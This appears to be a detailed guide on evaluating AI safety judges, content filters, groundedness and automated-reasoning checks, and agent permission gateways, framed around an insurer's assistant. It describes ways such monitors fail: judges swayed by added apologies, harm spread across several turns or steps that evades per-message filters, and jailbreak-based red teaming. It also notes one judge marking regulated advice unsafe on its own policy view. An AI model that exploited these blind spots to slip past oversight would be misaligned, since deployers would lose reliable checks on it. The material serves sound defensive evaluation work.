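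One study compared the verdicts of a panel of three AI judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with those of parents. Agreement between the panel and the parents was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, compared with 0.52 between pairs of parents who judged the same responses. When the panel passed one response to a prompt and failed another, people preferred the one that passed 89% of the time.

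The parents' figure comes from only 30 prompts, so it doesn't show that the panel is better than a parent. The parents agreed with each other on only 78% of responses, which means a judge this good would still disagree with a given parent about a fifth of the time. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues used human labels to choose the weight of each judge's score and the threshold for failing a response. An insurer that switches on a vendor's evaluator hasn't done this tuning. Microsoft's comparison with people doesn't include the match rates.

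### Accuracy on hard cases

Judges do much worse on responses that are difficult to classify. Schwinn, Ladenburger, Beyer and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, using five published attack methods. An automatic judge screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. The people found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of these flags were false positives. (The paper attaches its percentages to the wrong counts.)

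The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would score 50%. The paper reports the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, little better than guessing. Changing the score above which a response counts as harmful wouldn't have helped much. On one model's responses, the judge JailJudge had between a 48% and a 64% chance of scoring a harmful response above a harmless one, depending on the attack.

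These figures describe hard cases, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged. Every harmless response in the set had therefore been wrongly flagged by at least one judge, and few plain refusals, which are easy to classify, remained. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on a standard test and still do badly here, as these invented figures show.

| Type of response | Number | Judge's accuracy | Correct verdicts |
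|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as a plain refusal | 9,000 | 99% | 8,910 |
| Hard | 1,000 | 55% | 550 |
| All | 10,000 | 94.6% | 9,460 |

The four judges were also specialised models published by 2024, so a current frontier model might do better. The human labellers graded whether the model had tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. A judge that applied a different definition of harm would score lower for doing so.

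The results matter most for red teaming, where many responses are hard to classify. Collecting more responses to each request gives the judge more chances to wrongly flag one as harmful, and a single wrong flag is enough to count as a successful attack. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after Schwinn and colleagues corrected for false positives. The insurer's 500 ordinary questions probably produced mostly answers that were easy to classify, but if it runs a red-team exercise, it should follow Microsoft's advice and have people review the results.

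### When several judges make the same mistake

An insurer that doubts one judge could take a majority vote of several. This works well if the judges make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Schwinn and colleagues checked how each of four judges did on the responses that the other three all got wrong. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on these responses. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

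Human labeling errors could explain some of this drop. If a person mislabels a response, all four judges may be right and the study will count them all as wrong. Still, for several of the harmful requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other and consistently disagreed with the human labels, so their agreement alone is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel loses when its judges share errors. The study used general language tasks rather than safety. In the main one, nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The number of independent votes in a panel is approximately:

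effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If φ is the average correlation between judges' errors, k judges are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. Nine judges are therefore worth nine votes if φ is 0, but only one if φ is 1. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, a second judge adds less than half a vote to the first.

The panel of nine judges got 72.0% of the items right, and the best single judge got 71.8%. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed little of that gap. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

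People also disagree about many of these sentences, so the correlation might differ for safety verdicts. Panels can still help, and the *CAREBench* panel matched parents well. But it gave one judge 70% of the weight, so its success is weak evidence for majority voting. An insurer with a limited budget would probably learn more from having a person check some verdicts than from paying for a fourth judge.

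### Does a judge follow the deployer's policy?

A deployer that writes its own policy needs a judge that will apply it. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this, a property they call steerability. They gave 13 judges a standard policy covering misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information about these subjects counted as safe.

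They then changed the policy. One version treated everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. Another treated any mention of the five subjects as unsafe, including a request for resources on self-harm. The changes should have altered more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed only about 5%.

The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. They had apparently learned a similar definition of harm in training and kept using it when the instructions changed. So if the insurer writes a policy and finds that the judge agrees with its staff, the judge may still be using the definition it learned in training instead of the policy. The judge will then disagree with the staff where the insurer's rules differ from the usual ones, and those rules are the main reason to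 write a policy.

Suppose the insurer's policy allows graphic descriptions of injuries because claims handlers need them. A judge trained to treat gore as harmful may still fail an answer that repeats the injured man's description of his wound. The insurer would see a higher defect rate and might blame the assistant.

Alloula and colleagues tried removing the idea of safety from the task by keeping the definitions but asking the judges to sort each text into "category 1" or "category 2". On the multilingual prompts, this more than doubled the share of verdicts that changed with the policy. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would score 50%.

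| Policy | Text judged | Asked whether it is unsafe | Asked for category 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Prompts | 67% | 68% |
| Self-harm always safe, sex always unsafe | Prompts | 58% | 68% |
| Any mention unsafe | Prompts | 54% | 56% |
| Self-harm always safe, sex always unsafe | Answers | 69% | 69% |
| Any mention unsafe | Answers | 68% | 49% |

The neutral wording helped considerably in one case but made the judges no better than guessing in another. That failure was on answers, which the insurer wants to score. On two other test sets, the neutral wording improved accuracy on answers by about 2 to 7 percentage points under the changed policies. The neutral wording is worth trying, but the insurer should compare both wordings on its own answers before choosing one.

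Judges can follow unusual rules that don't conflict with their training. When the researchers declared ball sports unsafe, most judges classified more than 95% of a set of mostly sports-related texts correctly. The insurer's rule against promising to pay a claim is probably closer to this than to the changes on self-harm, because models don't learn to treat a promise of payment as either safe or dangerous. A judge may therefore apply that rule well and still fail to follow the one about wounds.

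Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, found judges much more responsive to a changed policy. They gave five judges records of AI agents' actions, first with a strict policy and then with a lenient one that covered the same risks but required a clearer or more serious violation. The change altered between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. It may be easier for a judge to become more lenient overall than to accept a particular kind of content it has learned to reject. Weng and colleagues also included many borderline cases, where a small change in strictness is more likely to change the verdict.

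The same study found that judges' verdicts can change when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes from rerunning the same test. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the five judges, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did. Weng and colleagues still call the model fragile, partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent wording, but those changes may just be random variation.

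The insurer can test its judge with a few dozen answers whose correct verdicts depend on its own rules. Staff would have the judge score them once with the policy, once without it and once with a rule reversed. If the verdicts barely change, the judge isn't using the policy. Staff should also save the policy's exact wording with the results, because even a minor edit to it could change the defect rate when the assistant hasn't changed.

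### Regulated advice and overt harm

AI judges agree with each other much less about professional advice than about violence. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess responses to two groups of requests. One group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire. The other concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

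The judges answered six questions about each response. The table shows their agreement in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two judges.

| Question | Advice and decisions | Violence and other overt harms |
|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 | 0.52 |
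| Does it explain its decision? | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Does it consider cultural cues? | 0.19 | 0.03 |

The judges gave the same verdict on whether advice was safe 74% of the time, which is no more than chance would predict. Two judges that each marked 15% of answers unsafe at random would agree about as often.

The study has no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right. Some of the disagreement was about policy: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 marked most of the advice as failing on the grounds that an AI model shouldn't give advice in regulated fields. Some regulators might share that view, but many companies would not. The comparison also favours the violence group, because the model that wrote the responses mostly refused those requests, and refusals are easy to recognise.

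Even so, the low agreement on advice matters for the insurer, because explaining what a policy covers is closer to financial advice than to violence. If the insurer asks a judge only whether an answer is "safe", the result may depend mainly on which judge it chose. A narrower question, such as whether the answer says that a claim will be paid, leaves less room for interpretation.

AI judges may be worse at detecting missing information than harmful information. In a small manual check, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed to detect when advice lacked a warning. In one case, it marked the Hindi translation of a response as unsafe because it had no warning, but passed the English original, which had none either. An insurer that requires its assistant to mention a policy's exclusions could check for the required sentence with ordinary software, which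 would give the same result every time.

### Apologies and other effects of style

Models often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so judges may learn to associate apologies with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* by adding an apology to the start of a response and leaving the rest unchanged. They asked 11 judges which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, because adding an apology does not make a harmful response less harmful.

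The table shows results for six of the judges. The middle column gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge preferred the apology, minus the percentage in which it preferred the original. The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the judges compared responses from two different models. It shows how many percentage points a model's win rate rose or fell when its responses began with an apology.

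| Judge | Preference for the apology | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The effect is much smaller when the responses really differ, but 15 points could easily change which model looks safer. The order of the responses had an even larger effect in the realistic test, shifting win rates by up to 29 points. Making responses longer hardly mattered. Some judges also gave different verdicts when shown the same pair again, with GPT-4 Turbo changing 5.7% of its votes.

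These are old models, and newer ones may be less easily swayed. The researchers work at Cohere, which makes Command R Plus, the model that was best at ignoring the apology. But another Cohere model, Command R, had a strong bias against apologies, so the results don't all favour the company's products.

A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of how easily style could mislead it. In most of the model families, the larger model agreed with people more often than the smaller one, but larger models weren't consistently harder to mislead. If most safe responses in a test set begin with an apology, a judge can score well by recognising apologies. Combining three judges with different biases reduced the influence of style but didn't eliminate it.

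The insurer's assistant will probably say "I'm sorry" in many of its answers, as it should to someone in hospital. If the insurer compares two models, a judge may choose the more apologetic one. This is less of a concern for evaluators that score each answer separately, since Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested only comparisons, but staff could easily check by adding an apology to some answers that should fail and seeing whether any now pass.

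### Judges from the same vendor

If the insurer's assistant runs on an OpenAI model and Microsoft's evaluator still uses GPT-4o, one OpenAI model is judging another. Several studies suggest that AI judges favour answers from models made by the same company, though mostly on general tasks rather than safety.

A judge's preference for its own model family is hard to measure because that family's answers may simply be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, therefore compared different judges' verdicts on the same answers. They used four families of open models and never had a model judge its own text. Gemma's answers, for example, received 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9% from the other three.

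Judges from all four model families favoured their own family's answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. A simpler method, which compares a judge's ratings of its own family with its ratings of the others, would have made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost neutral, mostly because their answers differed in quality. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to it, which may explain much of the preference.

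*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but the models' scores were close enough that these effects could still change a ranking.

Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't seem to do much to stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing the models' names slightly reduced this preference. Judges apparently respond to something in the text itself, so an insurer that removes the names before testing may still get biased rankings.

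There is less evidence on safety. In *CAREBench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 carried 70% of the judging panel's weight, and a newer Claude model had the lowest failure rate, 2.3%. Opus 4.6 may have favoured a model from its own family, or the newer model may be safer. The panel's agreement with parents is some reassurance, but it doesn't rule out a small preference. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried a quarter of the panel's weight, yet had the highest failure rate, 58%.

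A judge's preferences probably matter less when it is assessing an obvious threat than when it is choosing between two good medical answers. Using a judge from the same company as the model is therefore likely to be a bigger concern when the insurer is choosing a model than when it is looking for seriously harmful answers. If an OpenAI judge scores an OpenAI model a few points above a competitor, the insurer should score the same answers with another company's judge and have staff read those on which the judges disagree.

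## Can platform tools check that an answer is true or an agent's action allowed?

The harm filters and safety evaluators would pass an answer that wrongly promises the insurer will pay for the injured man's surgery. The platforms also sell tools that compare an answer with the insurer's documents or rules, and others that check what an agent is about to do.

### Comparing an answer with its source

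A groundedness check compares an answer with documents the deployer supplies and flags statements that the documents don't support. Microsoft's version can also correct the answer. In Microsoft's example, an answer gives a product's name as SuperWidget v2.1 and the source has v2.2. The service changes the answer to match the source, which it would do even if the source were wrong.

Suppose the insurer requires customers to call its assistance line within 24 hours of going into hospital, but the system still uses last year's document, which allowed 48 hours. An answer that gives the old limit is grounded in the document but wrong. If the assistant gives the new limit, the check should flag it as ungrounded, and the correction feature could replace it with the old one. In a 2024 version of its page, Microsoft told deployers to make sure their sources were accurate and up to date, which the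 tool can't do for them.

A document can also contradict itself. *VAKRA* (2026), a test of agents that draw on databases and documents, uses an AI judge to check groundedness. The judge is instructed to count a statement as grounded if it rephrases something in the document, even if another part contradicts it. Insurance policies usually list what is covered in one section and what is excluded in another, so a judge with these instructions could pass an answer that describes the cover but leaves out the exclusions.

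Groundedness checks are still worth having because they should catch an assistant that invents a benefit that isn't in the insurer's documents. Microsoft's check supports only English, so the insurer would need another way to check the assistant's answers in German or Thai.

### One insurance rule in logic

AWS sells a stricter check called Automated Reasoning. It turns a written policy into logical rules and tests answers against them with a solver. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the steps.

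Suppose the insurer's policy document promises to pay for emergency surgery after an assault if the customer calls the assistance line within 24 hours of admission, and not otherwise. Before any customer uses the assistant, the service extracts variables and rules from this text. The variables might be *assault* (true or false), *hours to call* (a number) and *surgery covered* (true or false). The rules would then be:

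1. If *assault* is true and *hours to call* is at most 24, then *surgery covered* is true.
2. If *hours to call* is more than 24, then *surgery covered* is false.

The injured man writes that he called an hour after he was admitted, and the assistant tells him the insurer covers his surgery. Language models translate his message into premises (*assault* = true, *hours to call* = 1) and the answer into a claim (*surgery covered* = true). The solver then looks for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. Rule 1 excludes any such case, so the claim follows and the result is "valid".

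The table shows how the result changes with what the man writes. In every row, the assistant tells him that he's covered.

| What the customer writes | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| He called after one hour | Valid | The claim follows from rule 1 |
| He called after 30 hours | Invalid | The claim contradicts rule 2 |
| He doesn't mention a call | Satisfiable | The claim could be true or false |
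| He called after one hour, and also that he first called after 30 | Impossible | The premises contradict each other |

The third result is probably the most useful, since the man's original message didn't mention a call. The service returns one scenario in which he is covered and another in which he isn't. The two differ only in the time of the call, so the assistant can ask him when the call took place.

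According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service only reports these results and never blocks an answer, so the insurer has to write software that decides what to do with an invalid one. The checks also support only US English and do not protect against prompt attacks, according to the same page.

### Where the guarantee ends

*interwhen* (2026), a paper on checking a model's reasoning while it works, distinguishes two properties that such a translation needs: each check must give the same result as the written rule on every input, and every written rule must have a check. Using a solver does not guarantee either property.

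AWS acknowledges that the translation step may contain errors because language models do it. *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of "2 years" of employment becoming 2 months. If the injured man writes that he called after two days and the translation sets *hours to call* to 2 instead of 48, the solver will apply the rule correctly to the wrong number and find that he's covered. Several models translate each text, and AWS measures how many agree. This catches a mistake that only one model makes, but the models can all make the same mistake, as panels of AI judges often do.

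The rules can also be incomplete. Suppose the policy excludes injuries that customers suffer while drunk, but the service failed to extract that exclusion. If the man mentions that he had drunk eight beers, the result is still "valid" because no variable represents the beers. AWS gives the example of a student with a fake doctor's note, whose claim to an extension might pass if no variable records whether the note is real. The service will probably list the note, or the beers, among the parts it couldn't translate, so the insurer's software should check that list before it shows a customer a "valid" answer.

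Ordinary writing leaves out things that must be stated in formal logic. If the insurer's document had lacked the words "and not otherwise", the service might have extracted only rule 1. Most readers would still infer that a customer who calls late gets nothing, but the solver wouldn't, so it would label a wrong promise to that customer satisfiable instead of invalid.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, found that this problem is common in real contracts. They relabelled examples from confidentiality agreements using strict logic, and 71 conclusions accepted in the original labelling needed an unstated assumption. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels. When five language models translated the contracts for a solver, the results were right 42% to 75% of the time, depending on the model. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 48%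 of the time. Wang and colleagues call translation the main bottleneck.

Their results also support using a solver. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a conclusion that didn't follow in 20.3% of the examples when it classified them directly, but in 3.9% with the solver. That is a large improvement for an insurer worried about false promises. Applying logic also helped in *PolicyGuard* (2026), which first turned organisations' policies into explicit rules. Its F1 score for finding breaches was 30.8 points higher than the best prompting method's.

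In *Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization*, Hou, Erata and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AWS, measured only the translation of natural language into logic. Five small open models matched the reference logic on the first attempt between 4% and 43% of the time, and extra training raised one of them from 16% to 44%. These results suggest that the translation is difficult, but they aren't error rates for AWS's product, which may use much stronger models.

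Even with a perfect translation, the check relies on what the customer wrote. If he lies about when he called, the answer is still "valid". The solver proves only that a claim follows from the rules and the premises, which is less than the "provably truthful responses" AWS promises on its product page.

### What "up to 99% accuracy" measures

AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in August 2025, in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). It repeated the figure the following June in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The most likely basis for the figure is a paper that AWS researchers first released in November 2025, three months after the launch. A later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*,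 describes the test in detail.

The researchers started with a public set of questions and answers about 59 documents. They altered some correct answers mechanically, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim. This gave them 377 valid items and 186 that the tool should not approve. They ran each item three times, which produced 1,689 verdicts. Nobody corrected the rules that the service had extracted from the documents.

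The 99% is a measure that An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals ÷ all verdicts) = 1 − (10 ÷ 1,689) = 99.4%

This meaning of "soundness" differs from the one used for a filter that blocks every forbidden output. It is also very different from accuracy, which ordinarily means the share of verdicts that are right. A tool that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100%. AWS's tool had an accuracy of 42.4% and confirmed only 169 of 1,131 correct answers (14.9%).

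An and colleagues count an approval as a "positive", so their "false positive" is the same as a miss by a filter. The table compares AWS's tool with some of the alternatives in the same test. The last row is a hypothetical tool, added for comparison.

| Tool | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Soundness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning, three translations must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
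| Automated Reasoning, one translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% | 50.2% |
| Three AI judges must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% | 52.9% |
| One AI judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 622 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 118 | 976 | 93.0% | 83.8% |
| A tool that approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | 33.0% |

AWS's tool approved fewer wrong answers than the AI judges did, which is an advantage when a wrong answer is a promise to pay for surgery. But it also approved far fewer answers overall. Of its 179 approvals, 10 were wrong, or about one in 18, compared with about one in 13 for the three AI judges. These error rates are the relevant ones for an insurer deciding whether to trust a "valid" result, because they describe the answers that customers would see.

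The ten wrong approvals could have come from as few as four items, since each item ran three times. Soundness also depends on how many answers in the test are wrong. At the same error rate, soundness would have been 98.2% if every answer had been wrong and close to 100% if nearly all had been correct.

An and colleagues argue that the low approval rate is deliberate. They say that in regulated industries a false approval does far more harm than a false rejection, and that the system can revise an unconfirmed answer or pass it to a person. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers that the tool approved from 9% to 46%. The tool itself judged the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show that they were right. The tool's result on the main test is a better sign: after up to ten rounds, it approved answers to only one of 14 questions that the documents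 couldn't answer, while the panel of three AI judges approved answers to nine.

People can improve the rules, too. In a small study of Ryanair's refund policy, the tool with uncorrected rules approved 2 of 18 answers it should have rejected and 11 of 44 correct ones. After people spent several hours correcting the rules, it approved none of the 18 and 20 of the 44. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people making the corrections, and with just 18 wrong answers, the tool could easily have approved none even if its true error rate were as high as 15%. The study also found questions that only the airline could settle, such as whether a passenger whose flight left five hours late could claim a refund after travelling on it. A travel insurer's documents probably contain many such gaps, and somebody with authority over claims would have to fill them.

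Nobody outside Amazon appears to have published a repeat of the test, and outsiders can't run the same one because the altered dataset isn't public. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), a paper on securing code written by AI, cites the 99% as a benchmark result for the tool. An and colleagues acknowledge that mechanical changes may not resemble the mistakes language models make in practice.

The insurer could run a more relevant test on a few hundred of its assistant's real answers. Claims handlers would mark which answers are right, and the insurer would then count separately the wrong answers the tool approves and the correct ones it fails to confirm. The insurer should also time the checks, because An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds, which a customer in a text chat would notice.

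### Harmful actions in harmless words

Suppose the insurer turns its assistant into an agent that can pay refunds. A customer asks for the refund on a cancelled trip, and the agent sends the payment tool an amount and another customer's policy number. The call consists of the tool's name and two numbers, so it contains nothing that filters for hate or violence are meant to block. Neither does the agent's polite reply, "I've processed your refund".

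*ToolSafe* (2026) notes that guard models built for content moderation struggle with the risks of an agent's tool calls. Two of Microsoft's three tools for this problem are the preview evaluators for prohibited actions and sensitive data leakage. Both need the agent's tool calls as well as the conversation. They work only when Microsoft's service runs them on an agent, so the insurer can't use them on its 500 saved answers. It would have to run the agent again, preferably connected to a payment system that moves no real money, since an evaluator can't stop a payment.

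The third tool, Task Adherence, checks a planned tool call before the agent makes it. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks an agent to write an email to a client, and the agent plans to send it. Task Adherence flags the plan because the user didn't ask to send anything, and the system blocks the call until the user reviews it. The same check could stop the insurer's agent from opening a claim when a customer has only asked whether he's covered.

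The tool might not stop an agent from refunding the wrong customer. A customer asked for a refund and the agent is paying one, so the action fits the request. To detect the mistake, the tool would need data showing whose policy number the agent had used.

Ordinary software can check whether an agent followed some rules. *VAKRA* includes tasks in which an agent may use only certain sources. A program labels every tool call by its source and compares those sources with the permitted list, so the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. An agent that gets the right answer from a forbidden source fails. The insurer could use the same method to check whether its agent ever opened medical records to answer a question about lost luggage.

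### Permissions compared with filters

A permission system decides whether an agent may use a tool, and with what inputs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one in March. A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and checks it against the deployer's rules before allowing it, rather than estimating how likely it is to be harmful, as a classifier would. The same request under the same rules always gets the same result, even if a customer has persuaded the agent to make it.

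According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the gateway refuses every request unless a "permit" rule allows it, and a matching "forbid" rule always overrides the permit. So if the insurer forgets to write a rule for a new tool, the agent can't use that tool, whereas a filter with a missing category lets the content through.

Rules can refer to the user's login details and the contents of the tool call, so the insurer could allow a refund only if the policy number in the call belongs to the logged-in customer. With that rule, the agent can't refund the wrong customer through the gateway. The table compares this rule, plus a $500 limit, with a check such as Task Adherence. The results in the last column are guesses based on Microsoft's description.

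| The agent's tool call | Permission rule | Check against the customer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Pays $300 to the customer who asked for it | Allows | Probably passes |
| Pays $300 to a different customer | Refuses | May pass |
| Pays $5,000 to the customer who asked for it | Refuses | Probably passes |
| Pays $300 to a customer who only asked about cover | Allows | Probably flags |

The insurer would benefit from both, because the permission rule can't show what a customer wanted or whether the refund is owed.

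Permission rules can contain mistakes, just like the rules in Automated Reasoning. In an AWS example, only a user called John may use a refund tool, and only for refunds of "$500 or less". The rule AWS wrote for this permits only amounts below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. This error is harmless, but the opposite error could let through a payment that the insurer meant to stop.

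Deployers can also describe a rule in plain English and have AWS's service translate it. The service uses automated reasoning to look for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive. Someone still has to confirm that the translated rule is what the insurer meant, which can be hard. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked people to review changes to access rules. On the hardest part of the task, people were right 39% of the time without the researchers' tool and 93% of the time with it. The tool describes in readable form the requests that a policy allows.

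The guarantee covers only requests that pass through the gateway. If another team gives the agent a direct connection to the claims database, the rules don't apply to requests sent that way.

### Harm spread over many steps

Ten refunds of $400 each would pass a $500 limit, although they total $4,000. The gateway checks who is making each request, which tool it uses and what details it contains, so no single request breaks the rule unless the insurer adds a running total to those details. Filters that check one message at a time have the same weakness. Albrethsen and colleagues gave this as the reason Azure did poorly on attacks spread over several messages.

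Several benchmarks from 2026 test guard models on an agent's whole record. In *ATBench* (2026), each example contains the user's requests, the agent's replies, its tool calls and what the tools returned, and the guard model has to classify the whole record as safe or unsafe. Because the benchmark doesn't label individual steps, a guard model could score well even if it flagged a problem only after the agent had acted, for example by paying a refund that wasn't allowed. *ToolSafe* labels each step, which is closer to what a guardrail has to decide while an agent is running.

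*UniGuard* (2026), which presents a new guard model, sorts agent records by what went wrong. It has 148 records about acting without adequate approval, 68 of them unsafe, and 116 about incorrect tool arguments, 48 of them unsafe. A refund with the wrong policy number would belong in the second group. The safe records would reveal a guard model that flags every payment.

Long records are difficult for guard models designed for single messages. *AgentDoG* (2026) found that ShieldGemma, which can read at most 8,192 tokens, failed on complete records because they were too long. The researchers also tested guard models by splitting each record into turns and counting it as unsafe if the model flagged any exchange between the user and the agent. This can't catch harm that appears only when somebody reads the turns together. It also multiplies false positives. If a guard model wrongly flags 2% of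 harmless turns, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one turn in a harmless record of 20 is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Results on these benchmarks show how well a guard model classifies records that somebody else collected. They don't measure how often an agent behaves unsafely in use, as *ATBench* makes clear. To measure that, the insurer could borrow the design of *RAIL Guard* (2026), which ran agents through the same scenarios with no guardrail, with a check on text alone, and with a check on each tool call before the agent made it. It used 1,600 runs per condition. The insurer could start with a few dozen runs using invented customers, some of whom share a surname or ask for the same refund twice. These would give it a first idea of which mistakes its agent makes and which controls stop them.

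## What does a pass rate say about the deployed system?

The violence evaluator passed all 500 of the insurer's test answers at its default threshold, but it would flag 20 of them, or 4%, at a stricter one. Some of the 20 may be harmless, and some of the other 480 may be harmful. The insurer can estimate the true rate of harmful answers if it knows how often the evaluator makes each kind of error.

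### Correcting a defect rate

The evaluator flags harmful answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and harmless answers at a rate equal to 1 minus its specificity. So:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges.

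Suppose the evaluator's sensitivity is 0.80. The table shows what a flagged rate of 4% would mean at three levels of specificity.

| Specificity | Calculation | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.03 ÷ 0.79 | 3.8% |
| 0.97 | 0.01 ÷ 0.77 | 1.3% |
| 0.95 | −0.01 ÷ 0.75 | −1.3% |

If the specificity is 0.97, about 6 or 7 of the 500 answers are harmful. The evaluator catches 5 of them and wrongly flags about 15 others, for a total of 20 flags. If the specificity is 0.95, the evaluator would wrongly flag about 25 answers even if none were harmful, but it flagged only 20. The estimated rate of harmful answers is then negative, which is impossible, so the result means only that the insurer can't distinguish the true rate from zero.

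Small errors in specificity change the estimate far more here than large errors in sensitivity. Raising specificity from 0.97 to 0.99 nearly triples the estimate, while lowering sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60 raises it only from 1.3% to 1.8%.

The uncorrected rate can also understate progress. If an evaluator has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and an assistant's rate of harmful answers falls from 5% to 1%, the measured defect rate falls from 6.9% to 3.8%. Harmful answers have fallen by 80%, but the dashboard shows a 45% reduction because most of the remaining flags are false positives.

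Both error rates depend on the threshold. An evaluator with a specificity of 0.97 would have flagged about 15 harmless answers, but this one flagged nothing at the default threshold. Its specificity at that threshold must therefore be higher, and its sensitivity is probably lower. The insurer has to measure both at the threshold it uses.

### How many human labels the correction needs

Microsoft doesn't publish its evaluators' sensitivity or specificity, so the insurer would have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample that both people and the evaluator have labelled. The estimates are uncertain, and so is the corrected rate. Lee and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that accounts for this. Leaving out some adjustments for small samples, its margin on either side is:

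1.96 × √(A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- A = flagged rate × (1 − flagged rate) ÷ number of answers the evaluator scored
- B = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of harmful answers in the calibration set
- C = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of harmless answers in the calibration set

When harm is rare, B is tiny and C is large, so most of the labels should go to harmless answers. For the insurer, Lee and colleagues' rule suggests labeling roughly nine harmless answers for every harmful one.

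The table applies their full formula to the insurer, with 4% flagged, a measured sensitivity of 0.80 and a measured specificity of 0.97.

| Answers the evaluator scored | Harmful answers labelled | Harmless answers labelled | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 100 | 0% to 5.8% |
| 500 | 100 | 1,000 | 0% to 4.4% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0% to 2.8% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.2% to 2.4% |

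The insurer would need thousands of labels just to show that the rate is above zero. In a more encouraging example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels produce an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. (By their formula, 200 labels in total give an interval of about 13 points, so they may mean 200 of each kind.) But an interval that wide is little help to an insurer whose true rate is probably around 1%.

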